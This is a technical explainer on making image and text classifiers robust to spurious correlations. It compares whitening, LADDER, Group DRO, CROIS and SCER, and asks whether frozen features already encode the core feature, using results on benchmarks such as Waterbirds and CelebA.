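Subtract the mean from each feature. The features then have perpendicular principal directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$, along which they are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2,\dots$. Ignoring directions with no variance, define for each one

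$$z_k=\frac{u_k\cdot x}{\sigma_k},\qquad v_k=\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot w)$$

The $\sigma_k$ cancels in the product, so the classifier's score is unchanged, but the penalty takes a revealing form:

$$w\cdot x=\sum_k v_kz_k,\qquad \lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Each $z_k$ has variance 1, so the size of $v_k$ measures how strongly direction $k$ affects the score. For the same effect, a direction with variance 1 adds 100 times as much to the penalty as a direction with variance 100. If backgrounds vary more than birds do in the feature space, the penalty is smaller for a classifier that uses the background than for one that uses the bird, even if both separate the classes equally well. The max-margin classifier has the same bias without an explicit penalty, because it has the smallest $\lVert w\rVert^2$ of all classifiers that get every example right by a fixed margin.

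*Whitening* means fitting the last layer to $z$ instead of $x$. The penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, which weights every direction equally. Whitening requires no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature.

The rescaling in step 3 of DFR is not enough to achieve this. It gives each feature the same variance but leaves the correlations between features, so twenty correlated features that respond to the background still form one high-variance direction. Full whitening magnifies noise when examples are scarce, because it divides by estimated variances, some of which are then close to zero. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, a standard statistical correction to the estimated variances.

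Whitening can't remove a correlation between the class and the spurious feature. In the worked example, minority accuracy would stay at 23%, because least squares without a penalty makes the same predictions however one rescales or rotates the features. Holstege and colleagues prove a related result: when the data have many noise features, the whitened max-margin classifier's weights on the core and spurious features approach the least-squares weights. In their simulation the core feature is very precise, and these weights are 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, after allowing for its larger scale. So whitening helps when a classifier relies on the spurious feature because of its scale, but not when that feature is the better predictor in the data.

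For their main benchmark test, Holstege and colleagues fitted an L2-penalized last layer to the training features. They balanced the classes on the image datasets but used no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over features with standardized variances. It also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but none on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a high-variance feature, and may be useful for judging entailment.

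Adding whitening to DFR significantly improved worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues say this is because the DFR classifiers for the other datasets already relied little on high-variance directions. The amount of data may also matter, because the penalty has more influence on the fit when there are fewer examples. In their version of Waterbirds, the validation set is as skewed as the training set and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample has 52 images. The balanced samples have 728 images for CelebA and 3,678 sentence pairs for MultiNLI.

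These DFR results are not comparable with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported, because their validation set was more balanced and they used an L1 penalty. The derivation also doesn't apply to an L1 penalty, because rotating the features leaves $\lVert w\rVert^2$ unchanged but changes the sum of absolute weights. Whitening therefore also changes which classifiers are sparse.

### LADDER: one final layer per hypothesis

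DFR balances the data for a known set of groups, but a language model may propose many attributes that the classifier could depend on. Balancing them all at once quickly becomes impossible. Five yes-or-no attributes and two classes make 64 groups, and some would probably have no images in Waterbirds' 1,199-image validation set.

LADDER, a method by Ghosh and colleagues, fine-tunes a separate copy of the final layer, $g_H$, for each hypothesis $H$, using held-out data balanced only for the attribute in $H$.

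For a new image $x$, LADDER computes the similarity score $s_H(x)$ for every hypothesis and uses the layer whose hypothesis scores highest:

$$H^*=\arg\max_H s_H(x),\qquad \text{prediction}=g_{H^*}(\phi(x))$$

LADDER sends an image whose best match is "water" to the layer it balanced for water. Choosing a layer takes little compute because the scores come from the classifier's own features after a linear mapping, and the text embeddings can be computed in advance. The layers do not merge into a single linear classifier, as DFR's ten averaged fits do, because different images use different layers.

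The selection rule has a weakness because LADDER's hypotheses name attributes that the failures lack. A waterbird in a forest is a typical failure, but its "water" score is low, so the rule is unlikely to send it to the layer balanced for water. The image can still reach a suitable layer if the hypotheses for landbirds include a background such as "forest" or "bamboo". Otherwise, it goes to a layer balanced for something else, such as flight, and that layer may still give the background a large weight.

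The rule also assumes that scores for different hypotheses are comparable. If one set of test sentences fits photographs in general better than the others, its layer could handle most images whether or not the attribute is relevant.

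## How does full-network group-robust training work?

Group labels can also shape the training of every weight in the network, as in Group DRO, which Kim and colleagues used with B2T's labels. Group DRO averages the loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Each $L_g$ is an average over the group's $n_g$ examples, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

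### The algorithm

The most direct way to follow this formula is to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of that kind unstable. They give each group a weight $q_g$ instead. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same problem, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. But the weights can now change gradually. Each training step has four parts:

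1. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network that reduces $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table follows three steps with made-up losses and $\eta=0.1$, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used.

| | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
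|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Loss at step 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| New weight | 23.2% | 23.7% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Loss at step 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| New weight | 21.9% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 30.6% |
| Loss at step 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| New weight | 21.0% | 21.9% | 24.7% | 32.4% |

At step 1, the weight of waterbirds on land grows by a factor of $e^{0.2}\approx1.221$. The four weights then add up to 1.086, so the new weight is $0.25\times1.221/1.086\approx0.281$.

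A group's weight depends on all its past losses, because repeated multiplication makes $q_g$ proportional to $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{(sum of its losses so far)}}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, if one group's loss stayed 2 higher than another's for 20 steps, the ratio of its weight to the other's would grow by a factor of $e^{4}\approx55$.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses the algorithm's error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover the networks they trained.

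### Why a large network can defeat the objective

With ordinary training settings, Group DRO hardly helped on two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tested. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training settings | Waterbirds: ERM / Group DRO | CelebA: ERM / Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM / Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
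| Strong weight decay | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

In the first row, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. A network that fits every example has a loss near zero in every group, so it is close to optimal for both objectives. The factor $e^{\eta L_g}$ is then close to 1, so the group weights barely change. The weights also have little effect, because losses near zero stay near zero when reweighted.

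The network fits the minority examples by memorizing them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why it might do this instead of using the core feature. They analyse a linear classifier whose inputs have one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on that example's particular noise. With enough noise features, this barely affects other predictions, but each memorized example adds a similar amount to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Unregularized training ends at the max-margin classifier, which has a small $\lVert w\rVert^2$, so training favours solutions that memorize few examples.

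In Waterbirds, a network that classifies by background must memorize the 240 training images that this rule gets wrong. If a rule based on the bird were wrong for 10% of images in every group, the network would have to memorize about 480, so the background rule would require less memorization. Giving the minority groups more weight doesn't change these counts, but subsampling every group to 56 images does. The background rule would then leave 112 images to memorize, and the bird rule only about 22.

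The proof requires that at most one training example in 2,001 belong to a minority group, which is a far greater imbalance than in Waterbirds. The experiments are better evidence about realistic data. In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with a group-weighted loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while those wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%.

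The Waterbirds experiment used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 and varied the number of random features computed from its output. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 features and at least 42.4% once the classifier could fit every training image. So a classifier on top of frozen features can also memorize minority-group training images if it has enough features.

Strong weight decay (a large L2 penalty on the network's weights) and early stopping keep the network from fitting every training example. The original Group DRO study used a penalty 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, or stopped after a single epoch. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but stopping after three epochs did.

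Regularization alone made ERM much worse on the image datasets. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on its worst training group fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO's was 97.5%. The two objectives lead to very different networks only when a network can't fit every example, because lowering the average loss then means fitting the small groups poorly.

The stopping point and the penalty also need to be chosen by worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for ERM that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data. Choosing these settings by average performance can therefore favour networks that rely on the spurious correlation.

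Even a regularized network fits small groups more closely than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a *group adjustment* to each loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_g\left(L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

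With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The smallest group must then reach a lower training loss than the other groups to stop being the worst. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it also lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

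### Balanced subsamples and weighted losses

One can also train the whole network on balanced subsamples or group-balanced batches, the same two options as for a new head. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their results on test data were:

| Full-network training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
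|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group-balanced batches | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group-balanced subsample | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

ERM does much better here than in the previous table, so careful selection can help a lot even without a group-based objective. Group DRO has the highest average over the four datasets, 80.5%, but all of its advantage comes from MultiNLI. On the other three it averages 81.3%, the same as balanced batches and slightly less than subsampling (82.2%).

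Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious feature is rare. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the classifier has to learn other features anyway. A balanced subsample removes a mild correlation but discards 96% of the data. Group DRO can instead adjust each group's weight according to its loss.

Subsampling depends much less on regularization than Group DRO or balanced batches do. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for balanced batches.

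They also point out that early stopping makes balanced batches behave somewhat like subsampling. Their best run with balanced batches on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. If an epoch draws 4,795 images, that run drew each waterbird on land about 64 times and missed about a third of the landbirds on land entirely.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters being trained, as it is for a linear head with the usual classification loss, some fixed set of group weights has the Group DRO solution among its minimizers. But those group weights aren't known in advance, and inverse group size is only a guess. For a deep network, where the loss isn't convex, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a one-parameter example in which Group DRO has a worst-group loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-group loss of 1.0.

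### What can change inside the network?

A new head can only recombine existing features. In the earlier worked example, the best possible head reached 84% accuracy in every group. If full training reduced the core feature's noise variance from 1 to 0.25, a classifier using that feature alone would reach 97.7%. Full training can also create a core feature that the network lacked.

Full-network group-robust training can also suppress a spurious feature inside the network. Suppose the only feature is the sum of the class and the background, each coded as $1$ or $-1$, plus noise. In both minority groups the class and background cancel, so the feature is pure noise and no head can tell the two groups apart. A head could subtract the background if another feature measured it separately, but otherwise the feature extractor has to change.

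These abilities come with two risks. The first is overfitting to small groups, because full training fits many more weights than retraining the head does. A two-class head on ResNet-50 has about 4,100 weights, while the rest of the network has over 23 million. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) give this difference as the reason retraining the head needs less data in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*.

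The second risk is damage to useful pretrained features. Gradients from a few dozen images, repeated many times with a large weight, can change features that the network learned from far more data. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that a retrained head performed better on feature extractors trained with ERM than on those trained with Group DRO or a group-weighted loss. So a group-robust objective won't necessarily improve features, even though training the full network makes that possible.

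### Group DRO on the head alone

Choosing an objective and choosing which weights to train are separate decisions, although the contrast between DFR and Group DRO combines them. Nguyen and colleagues separate them with *classifier retraining on independent splits* (CROIS):

1. Split the training data into two parts at random.
2. Train the network on the first part with ERM, without group labels, and keep the version with the best average validation accuracy.
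3. Freeze the feature extractor and train a new head on the second part with Group DRO.
4. Keep the head with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The second part of the training data plays the same role as DFR's held-out data. With 30% of the data in that part, CROIS reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 69.2% when both stages used the same data. On Waterbirds, the figures were 89.6% and 75.2%.

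Nguyen and colleagues also varied the objective and the trained weights, using the same 30% of the data for the second stage throughout:

| Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, group-weighted loss | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Head, balanced subsample | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Head, Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
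| Full network, Group DRO | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |

The first three rows show the effect of the objective. On MultiNLI, Group DRO beats weighting by 11 points when only the head is trained. Its advantage there was similar with full networks, so most of it probably comes from the objective and not from changing the features.

The last two rows compare which weights are trained. Training the full network lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 12 points on the image datasets, where the second part is small, with only about 17 waterbirds on land. Overfitting and damaged features could each explain the drop, and we can't distinguish them from this comparison.

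Full-network Group DRO does better when it can use all the training data. Nguyen and colleagues compare CROIS with a version of full-network Group DRO that reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, and CROIS scored higher on both datasets. But the Waterbirds figure leaves out the group adjustment, which raises full-network Group DRO to 90.5%. CROIS reached 90.3% with the same adjustment, so there is no real difference on Waterbirds. The clearer benefit of CROIS is that it needs less tuning. On CelebA, full-network Group DRO failed completely with a very strong L2 penalty, while CROIS gave similar results across all the penalties tested.

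### Regularizing the embeddings

Group DRO affects features only indirectly, through the classification loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced SCER in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. It adds terms that act directly on the embedding, which is the list of features $\phi(x)$ that the network passes to its head.

SCER computes the mean embedding $\mu_{y,a}$ of each group, with class $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and derives two directions from the means. For Waterbirds they are

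$$\Delta_{\text{spur}}=\operatorname{mean}_{y}\left|\mu_{y,\text{land}}-\mu_{y,\text{water}}\right|,\qquad
\Delta_{\text{core}}=\operatorname{mean}_{a}\left|\mu_{\text{waterbird},a}-\mu_{\text{landbird},a}\right|$$

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The first direction compares the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and the second compares different birds on the same background.

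The method then measures how strongly the head uses each direction. If $w_j$ is the head's weight vector for class $j$, $m$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the measure simplifies to

$$r(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{w_j\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{w_j^{\top}\Sigma\,w_j}}$$

The numerator is the change in a class's score when the embedding moves by $\Delta$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that score. The full objective is the Group DRO loss plus $\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{core}})$, where the two $\lambda$s weight the new terms. Because the directions depend on the embeddings, these terms can change the feature extractor as well as the head.

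The design comes from a formula for worst-group error. Park and colleagues assume two classes, Gaussian embeddings with the same covariance in every group, and minority groups that are almost absent from the training data. If changing the class shifts the score by $c$ standard deviations and changing the background shifts it by $s$, the worst-group error is usually $\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s-c}{2}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With $c=4$ and $s=2$, the error is 16%. Removing the background's influence, so that $s=0$, lowers it to 2.3%.

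The published loss doesn't quite match this formula, because it uses absolute values instead of signed differences and averages over classes instead of using a single weight vector. If two classes have exactly opposite weight vectors, their terms cancel and $r(\Delta_{\text{spur}})$ is zero however much the classifier relies on the background, so the support for SCER comes from its experiments.

In the main comparison, SCER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.2% and Group DRO's is 78.6%. But that is a weak result for Group DRO, well below what Sagawa and colleagues obtained. Park and colleagues also give a fairer comparison, with early-stopped Group DRO:

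| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped Group DRO | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| SCER | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.9% | 82.9% |

The gains on the image datasets are about one point, and the gain on CelebA is smaller than the standard deviation between Group DRO runs (1.6 points). The larger gain on MultiNLI is also doubtful, because Sagawa and colleagues had reached 77.7% there with Group DRO alone.

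SCER does much better than Group DRO when the minority is extremely rare. Park and colleagues tested both on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green so that colour usually matches class. When colour matched class in 80% of the training images, SCER scored 73.6% and Group DRO 73.1%. When it matched in 99%, SCER scored 56.0% and Group DRO 38.7%.

When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and Group DRO 44.1%. Group DRO has no loss to compute for a missing group, but SCER can still estimate the colour direction from the other class, which includes digits of both colours. This probably explains part of SCER's advantage.

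## Do frozen features already encode the core feature?

Last-layer retraining relies on the features the frozen network already computes, whereas Group DRO and SCER can change those features. If an ordinary ERM network represents the core feature well, training a new head may be enough. But "represents" can mean three things, and each requires separate evidence.

The core feature is *present* if some function of the network's features, however complicated, gives the right class in every group. It is *linearly readable* if a single linear layer can do the same. It is *in use* if the original head gives it enough weight to affect the predictions. Last-layer retraining requires the core feature to be linearly readable, and it helps most when the original head gives it too little weight.

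A feature can be present without being linearly readable. For example, if the class $y$ and the background $a$ are each coded as $1$ or $-1$, a network might compute only two features, $x_1=a$ and $x_2=ya$. Their product is always $y$, so the class is fully present. In the Waterbirds training set, a head that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, so ERM puts little pressure on the network to learn different features. But the two classes sit on opposite diagonals of a square, so a linear head can get at most three of the four groups right, and its worst-group accuracy is zero even on balanced data.

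### What a linear probe can show

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers fit to frozen features to find out what they contain. DFR's second stage is a linear probe, so its worst-group accuracy also measures the quality of the features. If a probe does well on new images from every group, the core feature is linearly readable from the frozen features.

A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, or present in a form that a linear layer can't use. The probe may also have had too few examples, or the wrong ones. Hill and colleagues' results on group balance imply that a poor score on skewed data is weak evidence about the features. In Holstege and colleagues' simulation, for example, an ordinary probe relied on the large-scale spurious feature even though the core feature was very precise.

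A high score doesn't show that ERM taught the network the core feature, which may have come from pretraining. It also doesn't show that the new head ignores the spurious feature.

### Birds without backgrounds

The best-known evidence that ERM networks represent the core feature comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network, with its original head, on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

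| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches class in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches class in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches class in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. When the backgrounds are removed, it classifies birds almost as well as the network trained only on birds without backgrounds. The original head made these predictions, so it must already give the bird some weight.

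The classifier fails on ordinary images because it also weights the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a class's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3, the total of −1 favours landbird even though the network has detected the duck.

The network in the last row of the table does about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained at 95%, even though it can't have learned the correlation, because its training images had no scenery. Unfamiliar clutter can apparently lower accuracy as much as a misleading cue, so low accuracy on ordinary images isn't enough to show that a network learned the correlation.

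The result also holds for backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the misleading cue. The network trained at 100% correlation scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

Refitting the head tests whether the core feature can be decoded from ordinary inputs, where the spurious feature is still present. The strictest test is the earlier experiment that left the minority groups out of ERM training. A new head raised that network's worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

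### Does Group DRO learn better features?

If ERM's features were the problem, a network trained with Group DRO should still do better after both networks get a new head. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with each objective, measured worst-group accuracy, then refitted every head on group-balanced validation data and measured again. Besides the usual benchmarks, they used FMOW, which contains satellite images in 62 classes of land use and buildings, grouped by world region.

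| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | MultiNLI | CivilComments (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original head | 69% | 44% | 31% | 67% | 61% |
| ERM, new head | 91% | 89% | 42% | 73% | 79% |
| Group DRO, original head | 91% | 91% | 33% | 74% | 80% |
| Group DRO, new head | 90% | 91% | 43% | 73% | 77% |

Group DRO leads by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA with the original heads, but the two objectives are within two points of each other on every dataset once the heads are replaced. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore came from a better-weighted last layer.

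The Group DRO results in the table use early stopping. Izmailov and colleagues found that training a new last layer could not improve the best Group DRO runs but could often restore performance in networks that had trained for too long. Late in training, the last layer seems to rely more on the spurious feature while the rest of the network still encodes the core feature.

This is strong evidence about Group DRO, but it doesn't cover later methods such as SCER, which act on the features directly. It also doesn't show that ERM's features are good in absolute terms. On FMOW, worst-region accuracy stays near 42% whichever objective produced the features. FMOW is hard partly because its test images are from later years than its training images.

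A new head helped little in detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a chest drain. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the network ranks positive images above negative ones, rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original head already weighted the features well. If so, the remaining problem is in the features or the data.

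### How much comes from pretraining?

ResNet-50 has seen a great many birds in ImageNet before it sees Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contributions of pretraining and ERM training by leaving out one or the other, then fitting a head on balanced validation data each time:

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
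| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the useful information comes from pretraining, because the training set has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to teach a network about birds from scratch. The 94% result on grey backgrounds therefore shows that ERM training kept the bird features, but it is little evidence that ERM can learn them from data with a strong spurious correlation. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, most of the useful information comes from the benchmark itself.

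Larger pretrained networks give even clearer evidence that frozen features already encode the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a much bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A linear head on its frozen features reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 94.3% after first training the network on Waterbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

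Across 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on FMOW, those with the best average accuracy before last-layer retraining also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy after it, and the relationship was nearly linear. The best worst-group accuracies were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both from ConvNext Large with ordinary ERM training and a retrained last layer. If ResNet-50's features are inadequate, one can therefore try a better pretrained network before a more elaborate objective.

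Pretraining helps less when the pretraining images differ from the task's images, but it still helped on satellite images. On FMOW, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 44% with a new head, compared with 28% for one that started from random weights.

Without pretraining, full-network methods might have more to add. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained ResNet-18 from random weights on six image datasets and measured accuracy on the minority groups. They added DFR's balanced set to the training set of the methods that don't use it separately, so every method had the same data.

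Group DRO beat DFR by 3.3 points on a version of Dominoes (described below), 3.4 on Waterbirds and 2.1 on Spuco-Animals, a four-class animal dataset. DFR won by 1.2 points on CelebA and 4.9 on UrbanCars, a dataset with several misleading cues, and the two methods nearly tied on the sixth dataset. So frozen features lose their consistent advantage when training starts from random weights, but training the whole network isn't consistently better either.

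### Stronger correlations and harder core features

When the spurious feature predicts the class perfectly, ERM can classify every training example correctly without learning the core feature. Whether it still learns the core feature depends on how hard that feature is to learn. The Dominoes datasets let researchers vary both the strength of the spurious correlation and the difficulty of the core feature.

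In the Dominoes images that Kirichenko and colleagues used, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, a very easy feature to recognize, which serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the class and comes in three levels of difficulty: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, and a photograph of a car or truck. They trained ResNet-20, a small network, from random weights on data with spurious correlations of 95%, 99% and 100%, then fitted a logistic regression to its final features using group-balanced data.

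At 95% and 99%, the new head almost matched a network trained and tested with the digit blacked out, even for cars and trucks. At 100%, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because they classified by the digit whenever the two halves conflicted. A new head still did well on the 7s and 9s and the clothing, but poorly on cars and trucks.

A high score could also mean that almost any trained network has features that happen to separate the two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network only to tell the 0 from the 1, without showing it the bottom half of the images. They then fitted a head to its features on the full images. The head scored 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks, compared with 50% for guessing.

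At 100% correlation, only the 7-and-9 network clearly beat this control, with about 99%. The clothing network did no better than the control. A new head can still use its features to tell coats from dresses, but that information probably comes from general-purpose shape detectors that the network developed for the digits. Such detectors aren't enough for cars and trucks. Below 100%, the networks beat the control on all three datasets, so ERM had learned something about the core feature itself.

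A second experiment shows the effect of correlation more gradually. In this version of ColorMNIST, digits fall into five classes and each class has its own usual colour. The network is a small one without pretraining:

| Share of training digits in their class's usual colour | ERM, original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
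| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%, so the features lose almost nothing when the link is as strong as 95%, although the original head gets much worse. Between 95% and 99.5%, the features also start to get worse. The original head could score 0% on the worst group with quite different features, so its worst-group accuracy isn't a good guide to whether a new head will work.

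The spurious correlations in Waterbirds (95%) and CelebA (94% of blond people are women) are both below the threshold for this drop. The threshold may differ in other datasets, because it probably depends on how hard the core feature is to learn and on the number of counterexamples as well as their share.

### Noise in the core feature

In all these experiments, the core feature determines the class without error. Real labels contain mistakes, and sometimes the spurious feature agrees with the labels more often than the core feature does. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) shows that in that case, ERM can make the features less useful for training a new head.

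Their model is a two-layer linear network that predicts a number $y$ instead of a class. The core feature predicts $y$ with an error of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. In training, the spurious feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, and at test time only the noise is left. The lowest training loss comes from a mixture that gives the core feature the share

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

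and the spurious feature the rest. The noisier feature gets the smaller share.

When the network stores this mixture as a single feature, a new head can rescale the mixture but can't separate its parts, so amplifying a small core share also amplifies the spurious noise. Suppose the core signal has a variance of 1 and there is only one learned feature. With $\eta_{\text{core}}^2=0.01$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2=0.04$, the core share is 0.8, and the best new head has an error 1.25 times the lowest possible. With the two variances swapped, the core share is 0.2 and the error is about 4.4 times the lowest possible.

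Ye and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. When the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after refitting converges to at most $1+\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the optimum as training continues. When the core feature is much noisier, the error can be far above the optimum.

They tested the prediction by flipping class labels. In the Waterbirds training set, the background disagrees with the class for 5% of images. They kept that figure fixed and raised the share of wrong class labels from 0% to 10%, in both the training set and the set used to fit the new head. The test labels stayed correct. Then they compared a new head trained on ImageNet features with one trained on features that had also gone through ERM training.

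ERM training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with correct labels but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong. It began to hurt at about 6% wrong labels, just above the background's 5%, which fits the theory well. On CelebA, after images were removed to strengthen the correlation, ERM training helped by 2.5 points with correct labels and by only 0.5 with 10% wrong ones. On the paper's own version of Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half was noisier.

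The remedy in *Freeze then Train* is to keep some pretrained features fixed and train the rest on the labels. The method first runs principal component analysis on the pretrained network's features, which finds the directions with the most variance without using class labels. It freezes the resulting features, which make up a quarter of the final set. It then trains a second copy of the network with ERM to supply the rest, and fits a new head on both parts.

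On Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels, this combination reached 92.4% on the worst group, compared with 87.6% for ERM features. Using only the frozen components did better, at 93.1%. When the pretrained features already encode the bird, the simplest protection against noisy labels is to keep the feature extractor frozen. The combination should matter more when the pretrained features are weaker. On Dominoes, it beat ERM features by an average of 4.1 points across 25 noise settings.

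Label noise is also a problem for full-network training, because Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, and wrong class labels raise the loss. Ye and colleagues did not test Group DRO in this experiment, but they tested two methods that concentrate on high-loss or misclassified examples without group labels. Both fell to about 78% on Waterbirds at 10% noise, well below ERM.

### Features that mix core and spurious information

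A new head may use enough of the core feature to improve worst-group accuracy without removing the spurious feature. Shape and texture are the clearest example. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture. When an image combines one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time, a percentage called its *shape bias*.

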